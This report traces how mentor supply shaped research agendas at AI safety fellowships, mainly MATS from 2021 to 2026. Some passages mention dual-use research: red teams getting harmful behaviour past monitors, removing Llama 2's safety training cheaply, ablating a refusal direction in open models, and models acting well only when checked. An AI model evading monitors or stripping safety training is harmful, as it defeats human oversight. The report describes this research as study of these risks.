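# How mentor availability shapes what AI safety fellows work on

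## How AI safety fellowships assign newcomers to research topics

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. An AI safety fellowship brings newcomers into the field through a few months of supervised research. Each fellow works on a project under a senior researcher, called a mentor, while a separate organisation runs admissions and provides office space and, in the better-funded programmes, a stipend. Mentors usually supervise fellows alongside a research job elsewhere, at an AI company, nonprofit, university or government institute.

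Most fellowships last about three months. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide for applicants, divides them into part-time, unpaid online programmes and full-time, paid in-person ones. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which runs online, offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Pivotal brings about 25 fellows at a time to London for nine weeks.

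MATS, which began in late 2021, is one of the larger full-time programmes and has published detailed accounts of its rounds. It counted 631 alumni by August 2026, and on its *Summer 2026* page it announced its largest round so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The round that starts in January 2027 runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley and London. MATS lists a stipend of $19,200, plus housing and travel, on its *Frequently asked questions* page. Fellows with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can apply to stay another six or 12 months, and about 80% of those who applied in recent rounds got the extension. A fellow can therefore spend more than a year on a topic chosen in the opening weeks.

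Fellows are early in their safety careers, though not all are early in their working lives. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues described a cohort of 63 fellows in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. Almost half were students, and 28% had a PhD or were working towards one. When MATS asked the fellows what they would have done that winter without the programme, 24% said independent alignment research with no mentor, and 21% said a job at a technology company outside the field.

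### Mentors first, then places, then fellows

MATS chooses mentors first and builds each cohort around them. Before the winter 2023–24 round, researchers who wanted to mentor filled in a form, which MATS's executives reviewed. The executives considered how much the person's research agenda (a line of work with its own questions and methods) might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, and how much research and mentoring experience the person had. They also considered what the mentor would do without MATS and how supporting the mentor would affect the wider field. The effect on the field mattered in practice because a cohort had about 60 fellows, and Rocket and colleagues estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers. Since winter 2024–25, a panel of expert advisers has rated the prospective mentors.

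Rocket and colleagues gave two reasons for starting with mentors. The number of fellows MATS could afford depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about that round's mentors. More importantly, in their view, mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects.

MATS next assigns each mentor a number of places, each funding one fellow, before anyone knows who will fill them. Mentors state the maximum number of fellows they will take. Of the winter 2023–24 mentors, 95% said that time spent on one more fellow would have come out of their own projects. MATS could not afford to fill every maximum that winter, so its executives considered where an additional fellow would add most, which led to intentionally uneven group sizes. An experienced mentor might get four places before a less experienced one got any, but a new mentor's first place might take priority over an experienced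 mentor's eighth.

Applicants entered only after that. In its call for that winter, MATS told candidates to apply to a particular mentor, who would review the application, and many mentors set their own hard questions. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in interpretability. David Dalrymple, whose questions were far more mathematical, asked for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system. These questions test ability, but they also favour people who already lean towards the mentor's subject. Acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33% across mentors.

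MATS has since centralised the early rounds of selection. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS (2026) selection data, summer 2026 was the first cohort with a central review; previously each stream (one mentor or a team of co-mentors, together with their fellows) had reviewed its own applicants. A companion page, *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, reports 2,203 applications for that cohort. Streams ranked 189 of those applicants, and 126 received offers.

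MATS central staff now screen applicants before mentors consider them. For the January 2027 round, applicants chose among seven broad tracks and went through central evaluations. Those who advanced applied to individual streams, where mentors still interviewed and ranked them. A matching process then combined the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own to produce a single offer per applicant.

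Applicants' preferences carry weight in this process. *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, part of the same unsigned analysis, reports that of the 108 people who accepted a summer 2026 offer, 40 joined their first-choice stream and another 26 joined their second or third. But applicants could rank only subjects that mentors had offered.

### How far mentors decide the project

The last step is to settle what the fellow will work on. In winter 2023–24, mentors most commonly did what Rocket and colleagues called "shaping" the fellow's research, which could mean anything from making a few suggestions to thoroughly rewriting the fellow's idea. Some mentors had more control and either assigned a topic or presented a list of possibilities.

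The descriptions that mentors wrote for the 2026 cohorts show that some fellows had more say in their projects than others. On the MATS website, mentors building cybersecurity benchmarks told applicants, "We will assign the project direction", but left the tactics to them. In an autumn 2026 MATS stream on monitoring AI agents for signs of scheming, all the fellows were to work on one shared project. Mentors from the AI company Anthropic gave fellows more say. Researchers pitched projects at the start, fellows had about a week to try some out and submit preferences, and assignments followed in the second week. The researcher who had pitched a project became its main mentor.

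Other streams left the choice of topic more open. A mentor in agent foundations, the theoretical study of how rational agents reason and when people can trust them, planned to discuss his current research and the fellows' interests and agree on a topic with them by the second week. On the page for MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting* track, a mentor offered to choose a broad area together with the fellow, though from directions the mentor wanted to pitch. MATS (2026) told applicants that most fellows scope an independent project with their mentor during the early weeks.

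Fellows often have a real say in which project they do, but the agenda it belongs to is mostly settled before they arrive, because they applied to a stream with a stated agenda and a mentor picked them for it. MATS described its system as a "chain of trust" in which advisers select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select specific projects. A cohort could therefore end up with a lopsided agenda mix (the shares of its fellows working on each agenda) even if every mentor were flexible about project choice.

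Some programmes work differently. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, lets fellows pursue a project "of their choice", according to its *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*. LASR, a programme in London, admits people first and pairs them with projects afterwards. yeedrag, an applicant who blogged about a season of applications, thought LASR's approach was risky for anyone with a clear topic in mind.

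### What the agendas involve

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so its developers cannot look up the rule it follows. In the branch called mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to identify the computations inside the network. A project might involve looking for an internal signal that a model is being deceptive, or trying to find out why it took a worrying action.

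Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. Some measure dangerous capabilities, such as how much a model could help with a biological or chemical weapon. Others look for bad tendencies, such as misleading users or behaving differently when tested. Researchers in this area also build demonstrations, such as breaking into a deployed AI product to show that it is insecure.

MATS has often grouped together two related problems, oversight and control. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise models whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for them to check directly. Control researchers assume that a model might be working against its operators and try to stop it from doing damage. In a typical project, they build a monitor that watches the model's actions, then have a "red team" try to get harmful behaviour past it.

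AI governance research deals with laws, standards and institutions. Its questions include what governments should require of AI developers, how to verify compliance, and how countries might coordinate. It draws on policy analysis, law and economics more than on machine-learning experiments, although technical governance overlaps with evaluations and security.

These boundaries change, which makes it harder to compare years. For winter 2024–25, MATS sorted its mentors into five tracks, one of which was interpretability. By 2026, interpretability, evaluations and control were in a single "Empirical" track, which MATS defined by its methods. Mentors' topics also change. Nanda's 2026 stream description includes projects that study a model's written reasoning rather than its internals.

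### Dividing the places

Fellowships can set their mix of research agendas in two basic ways. Under supply-driven allocation, organisers divide places according to which mentors volunteer and how many fellows each will take. If many interpretability researchers volunteer and can take large groups, much of the cohort will work on interpretability. Under priority-driven allocation, organisers first decide how many places each agenda should get, then find mentors and assign fellows to match. The choice depends largely on how much organisers trust their own ranking of agendas.

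In practice, programmes consider both mentor availability and their own research priorities. In winter 2023–24, MATS assigned places according to which mentors volunteered and the maximum number of fellows each said they could take, but its executives screened those mentors partly on their research agendas. In the comments below the retrospective, MATS attributed its planned mix of research for the following summer to both the available mentors and its research priorities.

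Under either rule, the same piece of arithmetic connects mentors to the agenda mix:

**agenda's share of fellows = agenda's share of mentors × (fellows per mentor in that agenda ÷ fellows per mentor in the whole cohort)**

If an agenda has *m* of the cohort's *M* mentors and *f* of the cohort's *F* fellows, then *f/F* = (*m/M*) × (*f/m*) ÷ (*F/M*). The mentor counts cancel, so the equation holds for any cohort in which each fellow and each mentor counts towards one agenda.

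In a hypothetical cohort, ten mentors supervise 30 fellows, an average of three each. One of the three interpretability mentors has eight fellows, and the other two have two each.

| Agenda | Mentors | Fellows | Share of mentors | Fellows per mentor | Ratio to cohort average | Share of fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3 | 12 | 30% | 4.0 | 1.33 | 40% |
| Evaluations | 3 | 9 | 30% | 3.0 | 1.00 | 30% |
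| Oversight and control | 2 | 6 | 20% | 3.0 | 1.00 | 20% |
| Governance | 2 | 3 | 20% | 1.5 | 0.50 | 10% |

Interpretability and evaluations have the same number of mentors, but interpretability has a third more fellows. Governance has a fifth of the mentors and a tenth of the fellows.

Organisers who want less interpretability in this cohort can change who mentors or how many fellows each mentor receives. Replacing one of the small-group interpretability mentors with a governance mentor who also takes two fellows would reduce interpretability's share from 40% to 33%. Keeping all ten mentors, but cutting the largest group from eight fellows to four and giving those four places to the governance mentors, would reduce it to 27%.

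This works only if the governance mentors want the extra fellows. If nobody takes the four places, the cohort shrinks to 26 and interpretability still makes up 31% of it. The equation is only arithmetic and cannot predict how mentors or applicants will respond to a new limit.

Actual figures from the winter 2024–25 cohort show a milder version of the same pattern. MATS reported 38 mentors and 77 fellows, or about 2.03 fellows per mentor. Interpretability had seven mentors and 18 fellows, or about 2.57 fellows per mentor. That is 1.27 times the cohort average, so 18% of the mentors supervised 23% of the fellows. Governance had six mentors and eight fellows, so 16% of the mentors supervised 10% of the fellows.

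If two people jointly supervise four fellows, an analyst can count them as one mentor with four fellows or as two mentors with two each. The agenda's share of fellows is the same either way, but the number of mentors and the number of fellows per mentor change, so any comparison between cohorts needs to count co-mentors the same way throughout.

In the discussion of the winter 2023–24 retrospective, Nanda said that the number of fellows is a much more important measure of where MATS's resources go than the number of mentors, because group sizes vary so much. Nanda added that the number of fellows is also harder to judge from outside. A public list of mentors doesn't show how many fellows each mentor has.

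## The first cohorts, 2021 to 2023: who offered to mentor

MATS started in late 2021 as a paid six-week trial run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), with Evan Hubinger as the only mentor. Hubinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on how a trained model might come to pursue goals its developers never intended. The organisers asked the discussion leaders of an introductory AI safety course to recommend promising participants, then interviewed the people they recommended. For ten hours a week, the trial's participants worked through Hubinger's reading list, and each rewrote and extended an existing piece of research from a selection he had made. Hubinger then judged the results and decided who could go on to a two-month programme, where fellows would work on problems from another of his lists.

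One person therefore set almost the whole agenda of the first cohort. The organisers' own priority was to get more people into "alignment theory", by which they meant reasoning about the problem from first principles rather than running experiments. Hubinger suited that aim and was willing to mentor, so the available mentor matched their priority. The organisers also invited other researchers to mentor in the next stage, but only those Hubinger already knew.

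The first MATS cohort was very small. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a 2024 survey report, had 72 respondents, or 46% of the alumni of the first four cohorts, which implies a total of about 157 alumni. The second, third and fourth cohorts had 149 fellows between them, leaving about eight for the first, or a few more if the survey counted people once even when they attended two cohorts.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
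|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2021–22 | about 8 (estimate) | 1 in the trial | – |
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |

### From one mentor to 17

The second cohort, in summer 2022, was the first at full scale. MATS's *Summer 2022* page reports 31 fellows and seven mentors, who came from organisations including OpenAI, MIRI and the open-source research group EleutherAI. The organisers had named six mentors when applications opened: Hubinger, Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong.

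In the call for applications, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, the organisers said they thought the field was too young for anyone to know which agendas would work. They wanted to support many different ones so that they were less likely to all fail together. They also thought mentor time was their scarcest resource, so they promised to be very flexible about how mentors wanted the programme to run and to let mentors leave whenever they liked. For the first few months, they generally preferred fellows to work on their mentor's agenda rather than their own.

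These aims are hard to combine, because the organisers wanted a wide range of agendas but had left most of the decisions to the mentors. Their only public recruiting was a sentence at the end of the call asking anyone who wanted to mentor to send an email. The range of agendas would therefore depend on who wrote in and whom the organisers already knew.

More researchers agreed to mentor for winter 2022–23. *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* lists 17 mentors and describes a separate stream for each research agenda. Hubinger, Wentworth, Barnes and Armstrong returned. The new mentors included Neel Nanda, whose interpretability stream later became very large; Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents; and Jesse Clifton, who studies cooperation between AI systems. Mentors would choose the fellows' research directions at first, and fellows would become more independent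 as the programme went on. Applicants could also propose their own research instead of applying to a mentor, though the organisers warned that getting in this way would probably be harder.

The list of mentors changed after it was published. Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, mentored that winter although he was not in the call, and at least one person who was in it supervised nobody during the main research phase. MATS's *Winter 2023* page gives a final count of 58 fellows and 17 mentors. The number of mentors had more than doubled since the summer, so MATS could take almost twice as many fellows while the average group became smaller.

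### Did large streams pull early cohorts away from interpretability?

Hubinger mentored in all of the first four cohorts and Wentworth in three, and neither is chiefly an interpretability researcher. If their streams were large, they could have shifted the early cohorts towards agendas other than interpretability.

Hubinger plainly shaped what fellows worked on in the first cohort. The evidence is weaker for the next two cohorts, because MATS's pages for them give the total numbers of fellows and mentors but not the number of fellows in each stream. The totals do limit how much influence one mentor could have had. A mentor with ten fellows would have had almost a third of the summer 2022 cohort, but only about a sixth of the winter cohort that followed. A single mentor could therefore have had the most influence while the programme was small.

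Individual fellows' work is better documented. According to MATS's profile of Johannes Treutlein, he spent summer 2022 in Hubinger's stream and co-wrote a paper with Hubinger on the risks of AI systems that make predictions and on strategies for using them safely. Treutlein then worked on a mathematical follow-up about how to reward honest forecasts when the forecast can change the outcome. This work was theoretical and did not involve interpretability. But Marius Hobbhahn, who joined Hubinger's stream the following winter, published several pieces on mechanistic interpretability, so a large Hubinger stream would not have pushed a cohort in a single direction.

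The evidence about Wentworth's stream is thinner because it covers only one fellow, Thomas Larsen. He was in the stream in summer 2022, spent the next winter with Nate Soares of MIRI, and wrote a long overview of the approaches that different AI safety researchers were taking. He later founded an advocacy organisation, the Center for AI Policy. His case doesn't show how big the stream was or what its other fellows did.

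MATS features eight papers on its page for the winter 2022–23 cohort. Four examine or alter what happens inside a model, and Alex Turner co-wrote three of them. In one, Turner's group found parts of a maze-solving network that tracked a goal's location, then changed them to redirect the network. In another, they steered a language model by adding a calculated signal to its internal activity as it ran. The other four papers cover a lie detector that needs no access to a model's internals, AI assistants' tendency to flatter users, a test of unethical behaviour in text adventure games, and the forecasting theory that Treutlein had worked on.

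The papers MATS chose to feature are a poor guide to how many fellows studied each topic, because some kinds of research are easier to publish. Still, they suggest that interest in models' internals was already substantial that winter, and that much of it came from a mentor other than Nanda. Large theory streams could plausibly have held down interpretability's share, but this effect hasn't been measured.

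### The summer 2023 cohort

MATS published much more about its fourth cohort. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues) describes 60 fellows working with 15 mentors, who represented a dozen research agendas. Ten of the mentors, including Hubinger, Wentworth, Turner, Nanda and Sharkey, had also mentored the previous winter, so much of the range of agendas carried over. The five newcomers were Ethan Perez, Jeffrey Ladish, Claudia Shi, Nicholas Kees Dupuis and a pseudonymous researcher called Janus.

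Mentors' standards for applicants also affected how many fellows worked on each agenda, and could leave an agenda with fewer fellows than planned, or none. Of 461 applicants, 69 got into a remote training phase. Mentors' acceptance rates ranged from zero to 31%, and one mentor found no applicant good enough. Two mentors selected again after the training phase, which brought the cohort down to 60.

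Rocket and colleagues reported a survey in which about a quarter of the fellows said they had total creative control over their research direction. Another quarter had picked a project from a list or been assigned one, and the other half were somewhere in between. A few fellows switched streams during the programme to work with a mentor who suited them better.

About a third of the projects that fellows presented in talks at the end of the programme were evaluations or demonstrations, and about a fifth were mechanistic interpretability. MATS's *Summer 2023* page mentions agent foundations, cooperative AI and activation engineering (Turner's method of steering models) among the rest. These shares are only a rough measure of how many fellows worked on each agenda, because some fellows' work did not feature in the talks and some projects counted towards more than one category.

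The demonstrations were often quick and concrete. Working with Ladish, Simon Lermen and Pranav Gade removed the safety training from one of Meta's openly released Llama 2 models for less than $200, while keeping its general abilities. Other fellows worked with Owain Evans to find out whether a language model could pass a test after being trained only on a description of it. This ability might help a model behave well only when someone is checking.

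In interpretability, Hoagy Cunningham and others worked with Sharkey on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can interpret. Nanda's fellows studied, among other things, how language models represent positive and negative sentiment.

If Nanda and Sharkey were the only mechanistic interpretability mentors, then 13% of the mentors accounted for about 20% of the projects, and their groups were roughly one and a half times the average size. This is a guess, because the retrospective does not match each mentor to an agenda, and other mentors' fellows may have done some of the interpretability work. The largest category in the cohort was evaluations and demonstrations, which a critic singled out.

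### The argument about legible research

In the comments below the retrospective, a reader objected that the mix did not look like a broad portfolio. The reader thought it partly confirmed a worry that MATS was concentrating on projects with clear feedback and easily understood results, at the expense of more speculative and neglected agendas, and compared this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people start aiming for it. Fellows have about two months for the main research phase and finish with a talk. It is easier to give a good talk about a benchmark or a broken safety feature than about a new theory of agency, which may produce nothing to show for years.

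Ryan Kidd, now one of MATS's two executive directors, disagreed, replying that MATS was mainly a programme for "prosaic" alignment, meaning work on AI systems built with roughly today's methods, so most projects should be of that kind. He thought projects that often "touch reality" were frequently the most valuable way to reduce catastrophic risk. He said MATS supported speculative agendas mostly for their exploration value, in case the field needed a new approach, and as a hedge. The same cohort, he pointed out, had included agent foundations, cooperative AI and "simulator theory", which treats a language model as something that simulates characters. He also acknowledged that funders' preferences partly determined which mentors MATS supported, and said it was looking for other funders so that it could support more speculative work.

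When another commenter asked what shares would have been reasonable, the critic tentatively suggested half the reported figures or even less, especially for evaluations and demonstrations. Halving the figures would have put evaluations and demonstrations at about 17% and mechanistic interpretability at about 10%, together just over a quarter of the cohort instead of just over half.

So part of the disagreement was about values and strategy, which the retrospective's figures couldn't settle. Kidd thought most places should go to research that could quickly be tested against evidence, and the critic thought more should go to neglected ideas. But the critic also assumed that MATS could have chosen a very different mix, and Kidd's next point addressed that assumption.

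### Only about two volunteers went without support

Kidd added that MATS had put out a broad call for mentors and ended up supporting all but about two of the people who expressed interest. With 15 mentors in the cohort, that suggests around 17 volunteers and an acceptance rate of nearly 90%. The rate for fellowship applicants was 15%.

The organisers therefore had almost no choice over who mentored. Halving the share of evaluations and interpretability, as the critic suggested, would have meant moving about 16 of the 60 fellows to other topics. If MATS had also supported the two remaining volunteers and given each four fellows, the average for that summer, they would have taken eight, about half the number needed. Even that assumes both worked on neglected agendas, and there is no evidence that either did.

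MATS had some control over group sizes, because money was short that summer and its executives had to ration places. They could have given more places to Wentworth or Clifton and fewer to mentors running evaluations, if Wentworth and Clifton wanted more fellows and had applicants they considered good enough. Without each mentor's maximum, it is impossible to tell how many places the executives could have shifted.

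Kidd's figure also leaves out everyone who never volunteered. Researchers with neglected agendas may not have known that MATS was looking for mentors, or may have assumed that it was not for them. Kidd accepted that the outreach might have room for improvement. Even if MATS executives turned away hardly anyone, a preference for legible work could have shaped who volunteered, through the people MATS knew and the funders it relied on.

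### The search for governance mentors

AI governance is the best test of whether more outreach would have helped, because MATS wanted governance research and looked for people to supervise it. Kidd described these efforts in spring 2024, in the comments on Rocket and colleagues' retrospective on the next cohort.

The first attempt was for winter 2022–23. MATS supported Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and on forecasting how AI might develop, and offered support to several others. Both took part in the training phase, but neither accepted any fellows beyond it, so no fellows in the cohort did research under either governance mentor.

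For summer 2023, MATS approached seven possible governance or strategy mentors, and one was interested. Kidd did not say who, but *SERI MATS*, the call for applications that summer, lists Kokotajlo among the mentors. He was not among the 15 who eventually mentored. MATS tried again for winter 2023–24, with little success, and the search did not begin to produce several mentors at once until 2024.

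Kidd offered two explanations. Several other fellowships, including those at GovAI and the research organisation RAND, were already making good use of the available governance researchers. Some researchers may also have been wary of MATS because it had "alignment" in its name and close ties to Berkeley's rationalist and longtermist communities, whose members worry a great deal about the far future and existential risk. The first explanation implies that recruiting a governance mentor to MATS might have taken one away from another programme. The second suggests that the supply of mentors depended partly on how researchers saw MATS, which its organisers could change, though not quickly.

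Kidd also argued that MATS had supported governance indirectly through technical work that policymakers could use, such as Barnes's and Evans's tests of dangerous capabilities, Ladish's demonstrations and Clifton's research on cooperation. This was a fair point about the work's usefulness, but the fellows on those projects were learning to run experiments or build theories. An applicant who wanted to learn to design a regulation or treaty had no mentor to apply to.

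## One mentor's large interpretability group, 2022 to 2026

While MATS was struggling to find governance mentors, it had an interpretability mentor with an unusually large group. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, first mentored for MATS in winter 2022–23. A year later he supervised ten of the cohort's 63 fellows, while the average mentor had about three. His group was large enough to shift the whole cohort's mix of research agendas. He could take so many fellows because he chose people who could work largely on their own, supervised them in pairs and was happy to spend his evenings on it.

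### Five weeks of selection

Nanda's applicants have to do some research before he considers them. For winter 2023–24, he set a ten-hour task with a limit of 16 hours. For the round he advertised in August 2025, he suggested about 12 hours and allowed up to 20, plus up to two more for writing a summary. Applicants picked an interpretability problem, tried to make progress on it and sent him a write-up of what they had learned. They could study the subject beforehand for as long as they liked, and Nanda strongly encouraged them to use AI models.

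He said he wanted the most promising people, not those with the best credentials. His ideal application would teach him something new by proposing an explanation for a model's behavior and weighing the evidence for and against it. Five of his eight fellows in summer 2025 had hardly any experience of mechanistic interpretability when they started.

About 30 applicants in each round then enter a five-week online training phase. Most of these trainees never become fellows with Nanda. In winter 2023–24, according to Rocket and colleagues, the first three weeks included lectures, reading groups, live sessions in which trainees watched Nanda do research, and discussions of whether mechanistic interpretability was useful at all. By 2025 these weeks were part-time and mostly self-directed. Trainees read papers, went to talks and worked together on projects lasting a few days. Nanda warned applicants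 that there was only one of him for more than 30 trainees.

The last two weeks are a research sprint in pairs, and Nanda chooses his fellows mainly on the results. In winter 2023–24 the successful pairs continued their sprint projects in the main programme, so they started it with a partner, a topic and some early findings.

| Round | Suggested length of task | Trainees | Fellows | Share of trainees who became fellows |
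|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 hours | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| Advertised in August 2025 | 12 hours | about 32 | about 8 | about 25% |

The first row leaves out 14 people who audited the training phase, knowing that they could not go further.

Most mentors that winter could judge applicants only by their applications and selection tasks. Nanda had also seen five weeks of each trainee's work, which made it less risky to take people who would have to work with little supervision.

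The training phase also spreads interest in interpretability well beyond the people who get a place. In the 2025 round, Nanda planned to train about four people for every one he would supervise. In summer 2025, five of those he turned down found other MATS mentors, and he helped another eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. Jay Bailey, who did not get through in winter 2022–23, told MATS that the training had helped him work out whether he wanted to pursue mechanistic interpretability long term. Itamar Pres, a trainee the following summer, said he had followed the field closely ever since. MATS chose to publish both testimonials, so they are probably more favourable than average.

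All this takes months, so Nanda's applications open before those for other streams. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (DMANET, 2025), a mailing-list notice, lists a deadline of 23 December 2025 and a training phase from 2 February to 6 March. The previous round's fellows were due in Berkeley from 5 January to 27 March, so Nanda planned to have about eight fellows and 32 trainees at once during the five-week training phase.

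His selection process stayed separate when MATS centralised its early rounds for summer 2026, so the unsigned analysis of MATS selection data excludes his stream from comparisons between streams.

### Six hours a week for eight fellows

In the round advertised in August 2025, Nanda offered each pair of fellows a check-in of an hour and a half every week. With eight fellows in four pairs, that comes to:

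**4 pairs × 1.5 hours = 6 hours of meetings a week**

Nanda meets his eight fellows in pairs, for 1.5 hours a week per pair, so each fellow takes up 45 minutes of his time. Meeting them separately for the same length of time would take 12 hours a week instead of 6. Over the 12-week programme, the paired meetings take 72 hours, and a fifth pair would add 18.

Six hours is a minimum, because Nanda also promises some support over Slack and supervises the fellows while they write a paper, which presumably means reading drafts. The figure also doesn't include the time he spends marking applications or running the training phase, and those might be a large part of the total.

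In Rocket and colleagues' survey of the winter 2023–24 cohort, the median fellow said their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them. The mean was three hours, because a few fellows got much more. Nanda's 1.5 hours is somewhat less than either, but the figures measure different things. His is for a planned meeting in a later round, while the survey figures are fellows' estimates of all communication, which could include messages. Fellows who shared a meeting might each have counted its full length. The surveyed cohort also included ten of Nanda's own fellows.

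The comparison suggests that Nanda's fellows didn't get drastically less contact than usual. The bigger difference is in how much time the mentor spends per fellow. A mentor who met three fellows separately for two hours each would spend six hours a week, the same as Nanda spends in meetings with eight.

MATS staff also take some work off mentors. In winter 2023–24 the programme introduced research managers, who met regularly with fellows, helped them plan and passed problems on to their mentors. Rocket and colleagues argued that this could let a mentor support more fellows. But the median mentor in their survey thought research managers had gained them only four productive hours over the ten-week programme, which would be a small part of the time needed to supervise another five or six people.

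It is harder to tell what fellows lose by sharing a mentor with so many others. By August 2025 Nanda had supervised more than 30 papers by MATS fellows, and he said that almost everyone in his recent cohorts had published at least one conference paper as joint first author. That record is strong, but his fellows had already come through a demanding application and a competitive sprint, and some had several good interpretability papers before they arrived, so they might have done well with a less busy mentor too.

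### Why one mentor wanted so many fellows

Nanda had nine mentees when he gave a 2023 podcast interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. He described himself as a fairly hands-off mentor. He met people once a week, suggested experiments, helped when they were stuck and otherwise left them to work on their own. He had been pleasantly surprised by how many capable people wanted to do this research, and by how much they could achieve with about two hours a week of his time per project.

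At two hours per project each week, mentoring all nine would have taken Nanda 18 hours if they had worked alone, or ten if they had formed four pairs with one person working alone. Either is a lot on top of a full-time job, and Nanda mentored in the evenings. He thought being very extroverted gave him an unusual advantage, because he enjoyed chatting about projects after work. His interviewer had heard from others that a one-hour call with Nanda could easily turn into two.

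Evan Hubinger, MATS's first mentor, had found another way to make time for a large group. According to Nanda, Hubinger was content to mentor seven people and set aside his Fridays for it. Most mentors seem to have had room for fewer fellows. Adding a fellow would detract from a mentor's own research, and a fifth of the winter 2023–24 mentors said it would also take time from their other fellows.

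Nanda also thought mentoring had been very good for his career. It had taught him to advise on research, come up with ideas for other people's projects, lead a team and make others more effective. At the time he was a research engineer at DeepMind and wanted a larger role in leading its mechanistic interpretability team. He felt much better prepared for this after almost a year of mentoring in his spare time, and he went on to lead the team.

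Other mentors reported something similar on a smaller scale. One from the winter 2023–24 cohort planned to take two or three interns at another research centre the next summer, and said that without MATS they might have had the confidence to take only one or two. So a mentor's capacity can change, and running a large group early may help them run large groups later. If so, an agenda that starts with a few willing mentors could increase its lead in mentoring capacity over one that starts with none.

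### About 60 mentees

Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers by September 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Seven of these researchers were then working at major AI companies. Nanda's page on the MATS website, *Neel Nanda*, now gives the number of fellows he has worked with as about 60, though it also gives a figure of about 50 alumni. Fifty would be about 8% of all the alumni MATS had counted by August 2026.

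In August 2025 he also published the backgrounds of the 33 fellows in his four most recent cohorts, which averaged about eight people each. Nine were machine-learning PhD students or recent graduates, seven were undergraduates and five were former software engineers. The rest included two quantitative traders, a neuroscientist and a former entrepreneur. A stream like this can bring people into interpretability from quite different fields, although all of these fellows were already interested enough to spend about a dozen hours on the application.

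Several former mentees have since supervised research themselves. The clearest example is Arthur Conmy, who works under Nanda at DeepMind and leads its applied interpretability team. Wes Gurnee, who worked with Nanda in winter 2022–23 on how language models store concepts, later helped him supervise fellows studying why models refuse harmful requests. Two other alumni lead research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

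Leading a team in a company or institute differs from running a MATS stream, and these are only a few of about 60 people. But Conmy and Gurnee both supervised work in the subject they had learned from Nanda, so a large stream can add to the supply of mentors for its own agenda a few years later. Governance had no fellows in the main research phase in those early cohorts, so it got no such benefit from MATS.

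### How the projects changed

In his early work, Nanda tried to recover the exact methods that neural networks learn. In one project of his own, he trained a tiny network to do addition on a clock face, where numbers wrap round after reaching a maximum (113 in his case). He found that the network represented each number as an angle and added two numbers by combining rotations.

Bilal Chughtai, one of his first MATS mentees, worked with him to extend this result to other mathematical operations, such as reordering a set of five objects. They found that a tiny network could solve the same problem in several ways, and that random differences at the start of training affected which ones it learned. In his interview with The Inside View, Nanda said that other researchers had since published a fairly compelling rebuttal of the method he and Chughtai thought they had found.

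Others studied superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. If networks do this, a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. In 2023, Nanda considered superposition the biggest open question in the field. Much of the later work on sparse autoencoders was an attempt to separate the overlapping concepts.

According to his MATS profile, Nanda has been more pessimistic about ambitious mechanistic interpretability since mid-2024 and has done less basic science. He told applicants in August 2025 that he was fairly pessimistic about completely reverse-engineering a model, and was now more excited about "model biology", the study of a model's broad characteristics, and about using interpretability to solve practical problems.

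| Period | What fellows worked on | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Small networks trained on mathematical operations | Recover the method the network had learned |
| 2022–23 | Superposition in language models | Find out how models store concepts |
| 2024 | Sparse autoencoders and related tools | Break a model's workings into parts that people can read |
| 2025 | Models that become malicious after narrow training, such as on insecure code | Explain the change and prevent it |
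| 2025 | Models that reason at length before answering | Find new ways to interpret them |
| 2026 | Deception, worrying behaviour and awareness of being tested | Detect it, explain it or stop it |

Nanda or MATS chose to highlight these projects, so they show what he emphasised, not how many fellows worked on each. The change was also less abrupt than it looks in the table. The project on refusals, from before mid-2024, already had an obvious practical result. The fellows found a single direction in a model's internal activity that controlled whether it refused a request. By removing it, they could disable the safety training of openly released models with little compute.

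The change affected applicants before they met Nanda. He gave them a long list of problems that currently interested him, and said he was open to anything that showed strong research skills but would be more excited by applications that matched his interests. He also warned them that it was easy to waste effort on sparse autoencoders when a simpler method would do. Someone applying in 2025 therefore had good reason to spend those first 12 hours on a different kind of problem from someone applying in 2023.

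### Two interpretability teams change direction

Nanda's whole team made the same change. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues said they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely over the previous year. Instead, they would choose problems that mattered for making advanced AI safe, try the simplest methods first and check their progress against measurable tasks on current models.

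One reason was that the field had made less progress towards full understanding than they had hoped, and most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reasoned at length and acted on their own. Another was that models had begun to do things worth investigating, such as recognising when someone was testing them.

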